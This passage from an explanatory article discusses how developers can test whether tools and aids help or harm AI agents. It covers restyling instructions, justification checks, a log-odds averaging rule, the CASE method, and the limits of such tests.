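Restyling is usually the easiest fix to try, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that it can have a large effect, though perhaps not on every model. The instruction that limited the tool's authority reduced harmful flips to zero for one of their three models but only to 37.4% for another. The developer also needs to check that a more sceptical agent still accepts correct aids.

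Requiring the agent to justify its decision, as Lunghi and colleagues suggested for linter alerts, is most useful when a true aid conflicts with the task. The justification should cite a specific passage, because a free-form explanation gives little protection. Zhao and colleagues found that the evidence appeared to support the answer in 36.6% of the wrong answers they examined, so software should check that the cited passage exists, and a person or a separate model should check that it supports the decision.

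Withholding the aid makes most sense where the agent already does well alone. Zhao and colleagues describe the agent's final belief as a weighted average:

final log-odds = (1 − λ) × log-odds without the tool + λ × log-odds suggested by the tool

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Suppose an agent averages its own log-odds with a tool's, giving the tool a weight of λ. If the agent gives the right answer a 90% chance and the tool's output supports it at 70%, weighting them equally lowers the chance to 82%. The researchers prove that the best λ is zero if the agent's own log-odds are at least as high as the tool's on average. This result depends on treating the two as rival opinions to average. Weaker independent evidence that agrees with the agent should still make it more confident, but averaging makes it less confident.

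Their data partly support the rule. Harmful flips made up 15.2% of the cases where the model's own support for the right answer was stronger than the tool's, and 0.5% of the others. Some of that gap is expected, because a model that starts nearly certain has more room to get worse than to improve. When the researchers randomly reassigned the changes in belief among questions of similar difficulty, 10.2% of cases in the first group still went from favouring the right answer to favouring a wrong one, compared with 15.3% in the real data.

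A deployed system has no correct answer to check against, so it can't apply the rule directly. Zhao and colleagues' method, CASE, runs the agent with and without the tool and compares the confidence of the two answers. If the answers conflict, it collects more before choosing. CASE worked better than existing ways of choosing by confidence, but the models often gave wrong answers with nearly full confidence, so some confident errors will get through. CASE also at least doubles the number of runs.

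### What the test can miss

Faults invented for a test may be easier to notice than real ones. A developer who writes wrong refund rules by hand may choose limits that look odd, while a real outdated rule looks normal because it was once correct. Saved examples of the aid's real mistakes make better tests, though a new aid won't have many.

The results also apply only to the system the developer tested. Jarmak gives the example of a search tool that helps only because a summariser shortens its output. A test with the summariser in place doesn't show how the search tool would perform without it. Two aids that are safe separately could cause errors together, for example if a summary repeats a wrong search result and the agent treats the repetition as confirmation.

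An aid can make an agent worse at some groups of tasks without lowering its average accuracy. If an aid improves refund decisions about electronics and worsens those about clothing by the same amount, McNemar's test on all the tasks will probably show no significant difference. Before seeing the results, the developer has to choose which groups to examine, since some group will usually look bad by chance.

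Finally, the model, the aid and the tasks all change after deployment. One way to track the aid's effect is to run a small random share of live tasks both with and without it. If the agent takes real actions, the extra run would need to happen in a copy of the system so that the agent doesn't, for example, refund a customer twice.
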